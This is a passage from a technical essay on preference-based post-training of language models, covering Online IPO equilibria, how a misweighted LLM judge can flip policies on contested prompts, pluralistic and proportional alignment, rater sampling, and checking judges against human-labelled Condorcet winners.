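where P(y over π) is the chance that a random person prefers y to a fresh response from π. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so P(y over π) − τ log(μ(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every response. At equilibrium the best reply to π is π itself, which gives

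π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y over π) / τ).

Online IPO differs from offline IPO because the policy appears on both sides of the equation. Offline IPO has the same solution except that the rivals come from a fixed dataset, so P(y over π) becomes a Borda score. With τ = 0.01, a frozen copy that gives each colour a third, and rivals in the same proportions, offline IPO would answer red 99.9 per cent of the time, while online IPO would answer blue more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Red starts ahead in the online version too, because it wins every comparison with green. But as the policy stops answering green, red loses those wins and has to beat blue.

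Switching DPO to fresh pairs doesn't have the same effect as switching IPO to them. Calandriello and colleagues find that, when there are only two possible responses, online DPO and online IPO converge to the same policy only if people are evenly split between the two. When preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the classic RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO.

The penalty for moving away from the frozen copy also weakens the guarantee of a maximal lottery. From the equilibrium condition it follows that

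P(y over π) ≤ 1/2 + τ log(1/π_ref(y)).

At τ = 0.01, a type of answer that the frozen copy gives one time in a thousand can beat the trained policy by at most 57 to 43. For answers the frozen copy almost never gives, the bound allows much larger margins. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) makes the related point that regularisation can change which axioms a method satisfies.

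### A 55–45 split and a judge that reverses it

Suppose a prompt has two plausible responses, A and B, and the frozen copy produces each one half the time. The target population has two groups, one with 55 per cent of people and the other with 45 per cent. A random member prefers A with probability 0.3 in the larger group and 0.7 in the smaller. Across the population, P(A over B) = 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.48, so a narrow majority prefers B.

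With two responses, the equilibrium has an exact solution. Write a for the probability that the policy answers A, and p for P(A over B). Then

P(A over π) = a/2 + (1 − a)p, and P(B over π) = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)/2.

The difference is p − 1/2 for any a, so the log-odds of A (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to B's) are (p − 1/2)/τ. At τ = 0.01, the log-odds under the population's preferences are −2, so the policy answers A 12 per cent of the time.

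Now a judge supplies the labels. It represents each group's preferences perfectly but weights the groups 40 to 60 instead of 55 to 45, perhaps because the smaller group wrote more of the judge's training data. It picks A with probability 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54. The log-odds become +4, and the policy answers A 98 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of A answers for this and other kinds of label once training settles.

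| Labels | Share favouring A | Online IPO, τ = 0.1 | Online IPO, τ = 0.01 | Online DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the population | 48 | 45 | 12 | 31 |
| Sampled from the judge | 54 | 60 | 98 | 83 |
| Population's majority label | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | tends to 0 |
| Judge's favourite every time | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | tends to 100 |

An error of six percentage points in the judge multiplies the policy's odds of answering A by e⁶, or about 400. On a prompt where 90 per cent of people prefer A, the same error would make no visible difference, because the policy would answer A almost every time anyway. A misweighted judge therefore distorts the policy most on contested prompts, where it can change which side has the majority.

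A larger τ reduces the effect but also makes the policy less responsive to real majorities. At τ = 0.1, the policy would still answer B 12 per cent of the time when 70 per cent of people prefer A. Developers may also have reasons to choose a smaller τ. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) tried penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 when training a small Qwen model, and the lowest performed best for every method compared. Real runs may stop well before equilibrium, which would leave the policy nearer its starting point.

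The reversal would be hard to notice in an overall win rate. If the whole population compared the two policies' answers, the policy trained on the judge's labels would win about 48 per cent of the time, and it would take roughly 3,200 votes on this prompt to distinguish that from a tie. The change is large within each group, with the judge's policy winning 33 per cent of votes in the larger group and 67 per cent in the smaller one.

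### Sampled labels and majority labels

A sampled label records the choice of one randomly drawn person, so in this example it is A 48 per cent of the time, while a majority label is always B. Calandriello and colleagues use sampled labels in their analysis. Training with majority labels effectively replaces p = 0.48 with p = 0. At τ = 0.01, this lowers the log-odds of A from −2 to −50, a probability of about 2 in 10²², so in practice the policy never produces A.

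With a small enough penalty, training on sampled labels would also remove A, since B is the Condorcet winner. But at the same penalty, the frozen copy has more influence with sampled labels than with majority labels. If the copy had answered A 90 per cent of the time, the policy trained on sampled labels would still answer A 55 per cent of the time, while the policy trained on majority labels would in practice never answer A.

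A judge that always gives the same verdict on a given comparison acts like a majority label, even if nobody intended that. A developer could instead draw each label at random using the judge's probabilities, but those probabilities measure the judge's confidence, not how people are divided.

In a cycle, the two kinds of label lead to different policies even without a penalty. Suppose 20 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 40 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then

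P(A over B) = 0.6, P(B over C) = 0.6 and P(C over A) = 0.8.

In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Here A beats B by 0.1 above one half, B beats C by 0.1 and C beats A by 0.3, so A, B and C get probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. B gets the most because it loses only to A, and narrowly, while A loses heavily to C. With τ = 0.01 and a frozen copy that gives each response a third, Online IPO produces similar probabilities of about 0.18, 0.60 and 0.22. Majority labels make every margin the same, so each response gets a third.

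Majority labels also break population-consistency. Suppose that in a second population of equal size, 80 per cent prefer B to A, 60 per cent prefer C to B and 60 per cent prefer A to C. Majority labels again produce a cycle, and each response gets a probability of one third. But when the two populations merge, 60 per cent prefer B to A and 60 per cent prefer C to A, so A gets nothing, even though it got a third in each population separately.

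A judge can even give probabilities that no population of people with consistent rankings could produce. If the judge raised P(C over A) to 0.9 and left the other two at 0.6, the three would add up to 2.1. In such a population they can add up to at most 2, because a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle. Training would still proceed normally, and the lottery would become 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Majority labels would still give a third each.

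### Whose preferences the guarantees cover

All these results take the preference probabilities as given. If a judge supplies them, the policy converges on the judge's maximal lottery, which reflects any Condorcet winner or cycles in the judge's preferences. In the 55–45 example, the policy that answers A 98 per cent of the time is an exact equilibrium for the judge's preferences. Most people prefer B, but nothing in the loss or the theorem shows this.

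Pásztor and colleagues list reliance on "a well-specified and representative pairwise preference function" as a key limitation of their method and of Nash learning, since such a function can be hard to obtain for open-ended tasks. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also warn that the preference data must come from a representative sample.

Stackelberg learning, the method Pásztor and colleagues propose, replaces the simultaneous game with one played in turns. A leader answers the prompt, and a follower sees that answer and tries to write one that people would prefer. The leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on. Without a penalty, it does not need to randomise, even when preferences form a cycle. In the 20–40–40 example, it would choose B or C, each of which keeps 40 per cent of the vote against its strongest rival, rather than A, which keeps only 20.

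The follower is useful when the same user can ask for another answer. If the three groups in the cycle are equal in size, a Nash policy gives a user their favourite within two answers 56 per cent of the time, and within three answers 70 per cent. With a leader and follower, the figures are 67 and 100 per cent. The follower could therefore partly compensate for training on an average of many people, if people's preferences really do form such a cycle.

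In the Qwen experiments, the leader's answers beat the starting model's 73 per cent of the time, and the follower's beat them 80 per cent of the time. The leader was level with a Nash policy. But the preference model that supplied the training signal also scored the answers, so these results show how well each method satisfied that model's preferences. A larger run used feedback from Skywork-Critic, a 70-billion-parameter judge, and any guarantee there covers that judge's preferences.

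### Hedging against the wrong population

A maximal lottery can change abruptly when the mix of people changes slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three language models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80 to 20, so their preferences form a cycle.

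If English speakers make up 51 per cent of users, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. At 49 per cent, the combined preferences form a cycle, and models 1 and 3 get 49.5 per cent each. A two-point error in the share of English speakers therefore moves almost half the probability to model 3, which previously had none.

Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst-case win rate across a set of plausible preferences, such as those of each language group. In their example, the robust lottery gives two-thirds of the probability to model 1 and one-third to model 2. It wins at least 40 per cent of votes in either group against any opponent, while model 1 alone would win only 20 per cent of Spanish speakers' votes against model 3. They also tested robust lotteries on data from LMArena, a website where users compare models' answers. The ordinary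 maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the robust lottery spread its probability over four models and had a better worst-case win rate across languages.

Their work concerns choosing between finished models, but the same mathematics applies to choosing between responses. In the 55–45 example, a lottery that guards against any weighting of the two groups picks A half the time and wins at least 40 per cent of votes in each group. The judge's faulty weights no longer matter, but the correct weights are ignored too, so a group with 5 per cent of the population would have as much influence as one with 95. The method also needs accurate preferences for each group separately, so it doesn't help when the judge is wrong about what a group wants.

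Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, train a policy for the worst case. It plays against an adversary that chooses both the rival policy and the preference probabilities, which must stay within a set distance, ρ, of the estimated ones. This addresses what they call fragile consensus, where a policy concentrates on a response whose lead is too small to distinguish from noise. On small test games, the method improved the worst case over ordinary Nash learning for every prompt. On summaries, outside LLM judges preferred its policy in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues say these experiments illustrate the method but do not verify its guarantee.

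The protection depends on ρ. If the judge's labels give 0.54, ρ must be at least 0.007 on their scale for the adversary's choices to include the population's 0.48. One of their suggestions is to set ρ from the statistical error in the labels. That error shrinks as labels accumulate, but a judge's bias does not. By a standard 95 per cent bound, ρ would be too small to include 0.48 after about 500 labels on this pair, and every further label from the same judge would make it smaller.

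## Choosing the target population and collecting its labels

To tell whether a judge misrepresents its target population, a developer has to first specify that population and then collect reference labels from its members. In the 55–45 example, the judge weighted the two groups 40 to 60, which is an error only because the target population divides 55 to 45. The same judge would be exactly right for a product whose users divide 40 to 60.

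### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic post-training treats disagreement among people as something a model should learn, not as noise to average out. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works and distinguishes three aims, illustrating them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

Overton pluralism means covering the range of views people hold, so the answer would include the cases for expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping the current rules. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a stated perspective, such as one that prioritises access for people with limited mobility. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people do. If half the population wants broad expansion, 30 per cent want exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, the model's answers should split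 in those proportions.

A judge only compares two responses, so the closest fit is distributional pluralism, under which the judge should pick each response as often as the population prefers it. A judge that always gives the same verdict on a given pair can't do this when people disagree about that pair.

Wu and Bodhwani add that anyone claiming pluralism must also state whose preferences define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Only 29 of the 70 works met their criteria for specifying both an aim and a real population, although some of the others come from neighbouring fields. To show why this matters, they imagine two equal groups, with 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second preferring option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gives the correct overall figure of 50 per cent, so the mistake would do no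 harm in training a single policy for that population. But if a developer combined the model's estimates for each group to represent a population that was 70 per cent the first group, the result would be 38 per cent for A, when the true share is 62 per cent.

### Majorities and proportions

Choosing the Condorcet winner applies a majority standard. If people prefer A to B by 51 to 49, a policy that always answers A leaves 49 per cent without the response they prefer. With more than two responses, that share can be larger, as in the earlier example, where six of the seven people did not get their first choice.

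*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes population-proportional alignment instead. Its main axiom requires the probability of each response y to be at least a fixed fraction, α, of the share of people who rank it first:

π(y) ≥ α × w(y), with α greater than zero.

At α = 1, the policy's answers match people's first choices exactly. Another new axiom limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under the proposed method, a group with 20 per cent of the population cannot push its favourite above 60 per cent. The other two axioms are standard. Moving a response up people's rankings must not make it less likely (monotonicity), and the policy must favour a response everyone prefers (Pareto efficiency).

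Random dictatorship satisfies all four, but it requires everyone's first choice, which can't be determined when each person labels only one pair. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. Every pair is tied in both populations, but A is the first choice of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second. Collecting one label each from more people would not help distinguish the two.

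The proposed method uses an upper bound on the share of people who rank each response first. Anyone who ranks a response first picks it over every rival, so that share can't exceed the response's lowest pairwise win rate, u. The policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its u. For the five colour voters, u is 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green, so the policy answers blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent, which happens to match the voters' first choices exactly.

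No rule can satisfy the proportionality axiom and also always choose the Condorcet winner, because choosing blue every time gives red's supporters nothing. A developer can compromise by making each answer's probability proportional to u × exp(βu), where β is a setting unrelated to the β in DPO. At β = 10, the policy answers blue 92 per cent of the time, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the Condorcet winner.

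Proportional alignment is also much less sensitive to a judge's errors. In the 55–45 example, the judge's labels would raise the probability of A from 48 to 54 per cent under proportional alignment, compared with a rise from 12 to 98 per cent under Online IPO at τ = 0.01.

However, a policy that answers red 40 per cent of the time does so regardless of who is asking. A random voter therefore gets their favourite with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the policy always answers blue. The proportional policy spreads disappointment more fairly, but it disappoints voters more often overall. A steerable model could give all five voters their favourite if its input identified who was asking.

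Experiments show the same trade-off. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy gave every film at least 49 per cent of its fair share on average, but won only 60 per cent of comparisons with a film picked at random. RLHF won 78 per cent, but gave no share to some films that had supporters. The trade-off was also clear when a small Qwen model was trained on invented colour preferences, but it was much weaker on more realistic prompts, for which GPT-4.1 supplied the labels.

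### Whom to ask, and how many

Whichever standard a developer chooses, the reference labels have to come from the target population. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard whose organisers recruited 23,404 people in the UK and US through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. They set recruitment targets for 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Even at this size, some groups cast few votes for each pair of models. In the part of the data that Khalaf and colleagues analysed, the largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. With 15 models there are 105 pairs, so the smallest group averaged about 13 votes per pair.

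Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected the Community Alignment dataset, mainly at Meta, and describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It has 233,319 comparisons from people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with HH, Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
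|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| People in demographically balanced subsets | none | 473 | 2,215 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Zhang and colleagues balanced the subsets on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or region, and they avoid calling them representative. The data in the last row are still an advance for checking a judge, because with only one person per prompt, a developer cannot tell whether nearly everyone would make the same choice or people would split evenly.

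Ten people may still be too few. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines the trade-off between more raters per item and more items. For DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each person's behaviour across items. For a toxicity dataset, it rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis treated separate batches of items as having separate sets of raters. These increases make sense because a harsh rater is likely to be harsh on every item, so labels from the same person are not independent. With only ten raters, the majority in the sample can also easily differ from the majority in the population.

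### Giving people something to disagree about

Labels can reveal a disagreement only if the responses differ on the point in dispute. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never writes the religious reply, no label can record a preference for it.

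To see how common this is, they commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. For everyday chatbot prompts, participants chose among two responses expressing opposite values, a balanced response, and a default response from Llama 3.3. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression. In every country, people's average preferences centred on the balanced response but spread widely in all directions. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their average scores were secular and self-expressive, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

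Ordinary sampling rarely fixes this. Across models, only 15 per cent of four-response sets included a traditional response, and 30 per cent included a survival-oriented one. The figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent when the researchers asked one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

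The difference carried over to training. Llama models fine-tuned towards one end of a value dimension on ordinary responses beat the original model only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Those fine-tuned on varied responses won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. A GPT-4o judge both labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show how people would rate the models' learning. But the same judge was used for both kinds of response, so the comparison between them is fair.

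An online judge has the same limit, because the current policy writes both of the responses being compared. If both are secular, the judge's preferences about religious replies don't affect training, whether or not they are accurate. A judge could therefore pass every check on a policy's usual responses and still misrepresent people's preferences about responses a later policy might produce. Developers need reference labels on deliberately varied responses as well as on the policy's own.

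### Choosing raters by lottery

A developer who already has labels can change which raters' labels count. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did this with sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. They started with 1,394 PRISM raters and took US adults as the target population. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, generally within a tenth of each category's national share. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members. An algorithm designed a lottery over such panels to give the rater least likely to be selected as high a chance as possible.

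The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' labels. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone's labels and weights each rater i by π_i, their chance of selection:

L_soft = (1/145) × Σ π_i L_i,

where L_i is the average loss on that rater's labels. Averaging prevents people who labelled more pairs from counting for more. The formula also equals the Hard Panel loss averaged over all possible draws.

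Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with DPO on each version of the data. They evaluated the models using 75 principles from an earlier project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for AI. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the principles and ranked the models' answers. At 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel model beat the one trained on all the PRISM labels in 62 per cent of comparisons, and the Soft Panel model beat it in 52 per cent.

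Better representation probably doesn't explain most of the larger figure. Both methods aim at the same demographic mix, so other differences must explain part of the gap between them. The researchers drew only one panel for the comparison, and Hard Panel training made about 20 passes over 5,737 pairs, while the other model was trained with two passes over 57,750. The Soft Panel result is better evidence about representation, but the effect is small, and that method also stopped prolific raters from having more influence. A later version of the work, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent".

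### Training on one group's labels

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested more directly whether it matters whose labels a model learns from. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, with an average of three raters per response. They then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from one group at a time, using the same amount of data from each group.

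Models trained on women's ratings produced text that was about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', or White participants' rather than Black participants', raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. Differences between groups' ratings therefore carry over into the trained models, although the effects are modest.

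GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, so the higher ones may not mean better responses. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants had. Training on their ratings may therefore have changed the model less, and GPT-4o-mini may also judge emotional awareness differently than they do. Its scores agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but that is little evidence of how well they agree with each group.

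Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, while training on majority votes reduced it by 0.158 and training only on unanimous ratings by 0.039. Averaging the ratings for each response reduced it by 0.229, nearly as much as using them all, so the number of ratings doesn't seem to be the main reason for these differences. An average preserves some information about minority ratings, which a majority vote discards. Lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean better representation, since a population could reasonably want something else.

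### Human rater pools are skewed too

Human raters also misrepresent populations. Neither the people who labelled HH nor the contractors in OpenAI's original project were a cross-section of the public, and a judge trained on such labels may inherit their skew. The usual reason given for singling out LLM judges is that developers can reweight a skewed pool of human raters by their known characteristics, but can't do this with a judge because it isn't made up of individual raters.

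The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose the raters in the 55–45 example divide 40 to 60 between the groups, so their labels favour A 54 per cent of the time, the same share as the judge's. If the developer knows each rater's group, weighting the two groups' labels by 55/40 and 45/60 gives the correct 48 per cent. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 of these labels are about as precise as 914 unweighted ones. The developer can't reweight the judge's output this way, because the judge provides only the overall 54 per cent, which many combinations of groups and opinions could have produced.

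Reweighting makes estimates much less precise when a group is nearly absent from the raters. If the group makes up 20 per cent of the population but only 1 per cent of the raters, 1,000 reweighted labels give an estimate about as precise as 215 labels from a representative sample. If the group has no raters, reweighting cannot correct for its absence.

In practice, many human datasets can't be reweighted either. HH doesn't identify its raters, and Sana and colleagues note that few public preference datasets record demographics in as much detail as PRISM. The developer also has to weight on the right characteristics. Only 56 of the 145 people on the panel chosen to match US adults took part from the US, but the panel still met its quotas because none was set for country.

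The reply also assumes that group membership predicts preferences, and the evidence is mixed. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised ratings of toxicity and hate speech to raters' ethnicity and gender. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) finds that combinations of demographic characteristics help predict labels, but cites earlier work in which single characteristics did no better than randomly shuffled groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each scenario and demographic groups gave similar answers, so reweighting the groups would have changed little.

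Even where groups differ on average, members of the same group may disagree widely. Agreement on toxicity ratings within Ali and colleagues' groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A few raters from a group may therefore represent the rest poorly, especially if the people who sign up for paid surveys are unusual. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions about values without holding a real opinion, a problem that no weights can fix.

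The claim that a judge has no membership holds only for a judge that gives one verdict as an unspecified expert. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) estimates which people's content-moderation labels are closest to a model's. In most of its tests, the closest were those of women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania, and the furthest were those of men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa. A developer can use this to decide where to look for errors, but can't give young men's votes more weight, because the judge's single verdict isn't made up of separate votes.

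A developer can, however, build a judge from simulated raters and reweight their labels. Jury Learning (Gordon et al., 2022) predicts how individual raters would label an item and lets the developer choose the demographic mix of the simulated jury. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a similar jury of simulated PRISM raters and finds that the jury's composition and voting rule can change the outcome substantially, particularly when the jurors' preferences differ.

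With such a judge, a developer could correct a 40–60 mix by reweighting as easily as with human raters, but this would correct only the mix. If the simulated members of a group vote differently from the real ones, as in Wu and Bodhwani's reversed groups, the correct weights can still produce the wrong majority. To detect this, the developer would need labels from real members of each group, which could also be used to correct the judge statistically.

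## Checking the judge against labelled Condorcet winners

A developer could collect preferences from real members of a population during training instead of simulating them. *EGGROLL-IPO* (Lamerton, Sarkar et al., ICML 2026 workshop) proposes a way to do this. Its method aims for the maximal lottery of whatever preferences it receives. If an LLM judge supplies those preferences, someone has to check the judge. The most direct check is to take prompts for which people's votes have identified a Condorcet winner and count how often the judge picks that response over its rivals.

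### One number per worker

Training a large model usually takes many machines, or workers. In standard RLHF, each worker computes a gradient, which holds one adjustment for every parameter in the model, and the workers combine their gradients before each update. Combining gradients for billions of parameters requires very fast connections between workers. Lamerton and colleagues argue that this requirement rules out training in which workers train on different preferences.

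Evolution strategies don't need gradients. Each worker makes a small random change to the model's weights, tests the changed model and reports a single number, its fitness. The shared model then moves towards the changes that scored well. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made this practical for large language models with a method called EGGROLL. For a weight matrix M, a training step goes like this:

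1. Worker i draws two thin random matrices, A and B, and multiplies them to get a random change E_i = ABᵀ/√r. The rank r, which is the number of columns in A and B, can be as low as 1.
2. The worker adds σE_i to M, where σ sets the size of the change, and measures the fitness f_i of the changed model.
3. The workers exchange their fitness numbers. They know one another's random seeds, so each can rebuild everyone's changes without receiving them.
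4. Every worker makes the same update, M ← M + (α/N) Σ E_j f_j, where α is the step size and N is the number of workers.

A full random change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices used at rank 1 have 8,192 in total. Sarkar and colleagues report that using the thin matrices makes training about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies for billion-parameter models with many workers. They also found EGGROLL competitive with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on reasoning tasks.

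*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) finds that, at a width of 4,096, these simple rank-1 changes make the estimated update only 0.098 per cent noisier than full random changes would. However, the update's average direction can differ from the gradient. The paper gives a small example in which the rank-1 update moves away from an optimum that the rank-2 update approaches. This can't happen if fitness is a quadratic function of the weights. That guarantee doesn't cover the Online IPO loss, which is quadratic in log-probabilities, because log-probabilities are not linear in the weights. The practical risk may still be small, since the example is artificial and the discrepancy shrinks as the random changes get smaller.

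Lamerton and colleagues use the Online IPO loss as the fitness, so a lower loss is fitter. At τ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the picked response's lead is 5. If one worker's changed model gives a lead of 2 and another's gives a lead of 3, their losses are 9 and 4, so the shared model moves towards the second worker's change.

Three experiments compared the Online IPO fitness with a naive one of plus or minus 1, keeping EGGROLL as the optimiser. One used cyclic preferences, another tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives (adding an option like green shouldn't change the choice between red and blue), and the third tested convergence on whole sequences of text. The Online IPO fitness did better across the three. These were controlled experiments on the choice of loss, and the abstract mentions neither an LLM judge nor a check of one.

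Evolution strategies can also break an assumption in the theory. Calandriello and colleagues proved that Online IPO matches self-play when the update treats the sampled pairs as given. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) makes the same assumption for a more general version of the loss. With EGGROLL, if each worker wrote pairs with its own perturbed copy of the model, fitness would also depend on which pairs that copy wrote. At τ = 0.1, the lowest average loss is 0 on a pair where everyone agrees and 25 on one that divides people evenly, so training would favour models that write pairs people agree on.

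Workers can avoid this by testing their changed models on pairs written by the shared model. A fixed set of pairs would not be a safe alternative. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that no fixed method of sampling pairs makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences, although for any given set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, some method does.

### Running the check

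In a controlled experiment, researchers can choose the preferences and therefore know the winner. For a real population, the developer has to find it:

1. Collect several candidate responses to each prompt, including some written to differ from the policy's usual answers.
2. For every pair of candidates, ask members of the target population which one they prefer. Four candidates make six pairs.
3. Label as the winner the candidate that a majority preferred to each of the others. Set aside prompts that have none.
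4. Show the judge the labelled winner against each rival, in both orders. With four candidates, this takes six verdicts.
5. Calculate the share of pairs in which the judge picked the winner, and the share of prompts on which it picked the winner against every rival.

When swapping the order of two responses changes the judge's verdict, the check should handle the contradiction the same way the training loop does. A judge that always picks the response shown first scores 50 per cent on each pair if each order counts separately, and zero if it has to be right in both. If training averages the judge's probabilities over both orders, the check should do the same.

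Only the pairs that include the labelled winner count towards the score. When the judge fails, the remaining pairs show whether it has a different winner or its preferences form a cycle. The developer can't infer these preferences from the other pairs, because they may not be transitive. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found cycles in LLM judges' preferences on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers with those of a baseline model, and the rankings therefore depended on the choice of baseline. Comparing every candidate with a single reference response would take fewer comparisons, but the result could similarly depend on the choice of reference.

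Accuracy per prompt is usually much lower than accuracy per pair. If a judge is right on 90 per cent of pairs and its errors are independent, it picks the winner over all three other candidates on 73 per cent of prompts (0.9³). The table gives the percentage for longer lists of candidates.

| Candidates per prompt | 90% accuracy per pair | 97% accuracy per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 97 |
| 4 | 73 | 91 |
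| 8 | 48 | 81 |
| 16 | 21 | 63 |

A judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge biased against short responses, for example, may reject a short winner in all three of its comparisons. With four candidates and 90 per cent accuracy per pair, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the winner in all three comparisons can be anywhere from 70 per cent, if no prompt has more than one error, to 90 per cent, if all the errors fall on the same prompts. The developer has to measure this share directly. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would succeed on 12.5 per cent of prompts, and one that ranked the four candidates at random would succeed on 25 per cent.

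Accuracy per prompt matters because misjudging a single pair can change the policy. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four responses, here called A to D. D beats A with 53 per cent of the vote, B with 52 and C with 51. Among the other three, A beats B with 51 per cent, B beats C with 51 and C beats A with 54. D is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always returns it.

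If a judge reproduces all these percentages except that it gives D 49 per cent against C instead of 51, it has no Condorcet winner, because D beats B, B beats C and C beats D. Its maximal lottery returns C half the time, and B and D a quarter of the time each. The judge agrees with the majority on five of the six pairs and is two points off on the other, yet D's share falls from 100 to 25 per cent.

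### Easy and contested prompts

A judge's overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Suppose the check has one pair per prompt, and the judge agrees with the majority on 98 per cent of 800 easy prompts and 55 per cent of 200 contested ones. It gets 784 + 110 = 894 prompts right, or 89.4 per cent. A judge that was right on 90 per cent of each kind would have almost the same overall accuracy, but would be far more reliable on the contested prompts, where errors change the policy most.

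The overall score can also rise without any improvement in the judge. Adding another 1,000 easy prompts would bring it to 93.7 per cent. Developers would raise it in the same way by choosing prompts for their clear right answers or by dropping pairs on which raters disagreed.

The obvious remedy is to report accuracy separately for narrow and wide majorities, which requires many contested prompts. With 200, the 95 per cent confidence interval around an accuracy of 55 per cent runs from 48 to 62 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

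### When the labelled winner is wrong

Reference labels are also least reliable on contested pairs. If 55 per cent of the population prefers A to B and five randomly chosen people vote, the majority prefers B 41 per cent of the time. With eleven people, the figure is still 37 per cent. It takes about 270 people to bring it down to 5 per cent.

Keeping only unanimous votes doesn't solve this. On a pair where the population splits 55–45 in favour of A, five people all prefer A about 5 per cent of the time and all prefer B about 2 per cent of the time. So 27 per cent of the unanimous results are wrong, and the developer has discarded most of the contested pairs.

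These errors make a good judge score badly. A judge that always picked the population's choice on 55–45 pairs would agree with five-person majorities only 59 per cent of the time, while one that was always wrong would agree 41 per cent of the time. If all 200 contested prompts had 55–45 splits and five raters, and the judge's errors were unrelated to the raters', a score of 55 per cent would mean the judge was right about 77 per cent of the time. The same score against labels from thousands of people would mean the judge was close to guessing.

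A developer can't simply apply this correction to a real dataset, because it requires the true size of each majority, which five votes estimate poorly. Using more raters on fewer, contested pairs would help. Easy pairs need few raters, since with 90 per cent support, the majority vote of five raters is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

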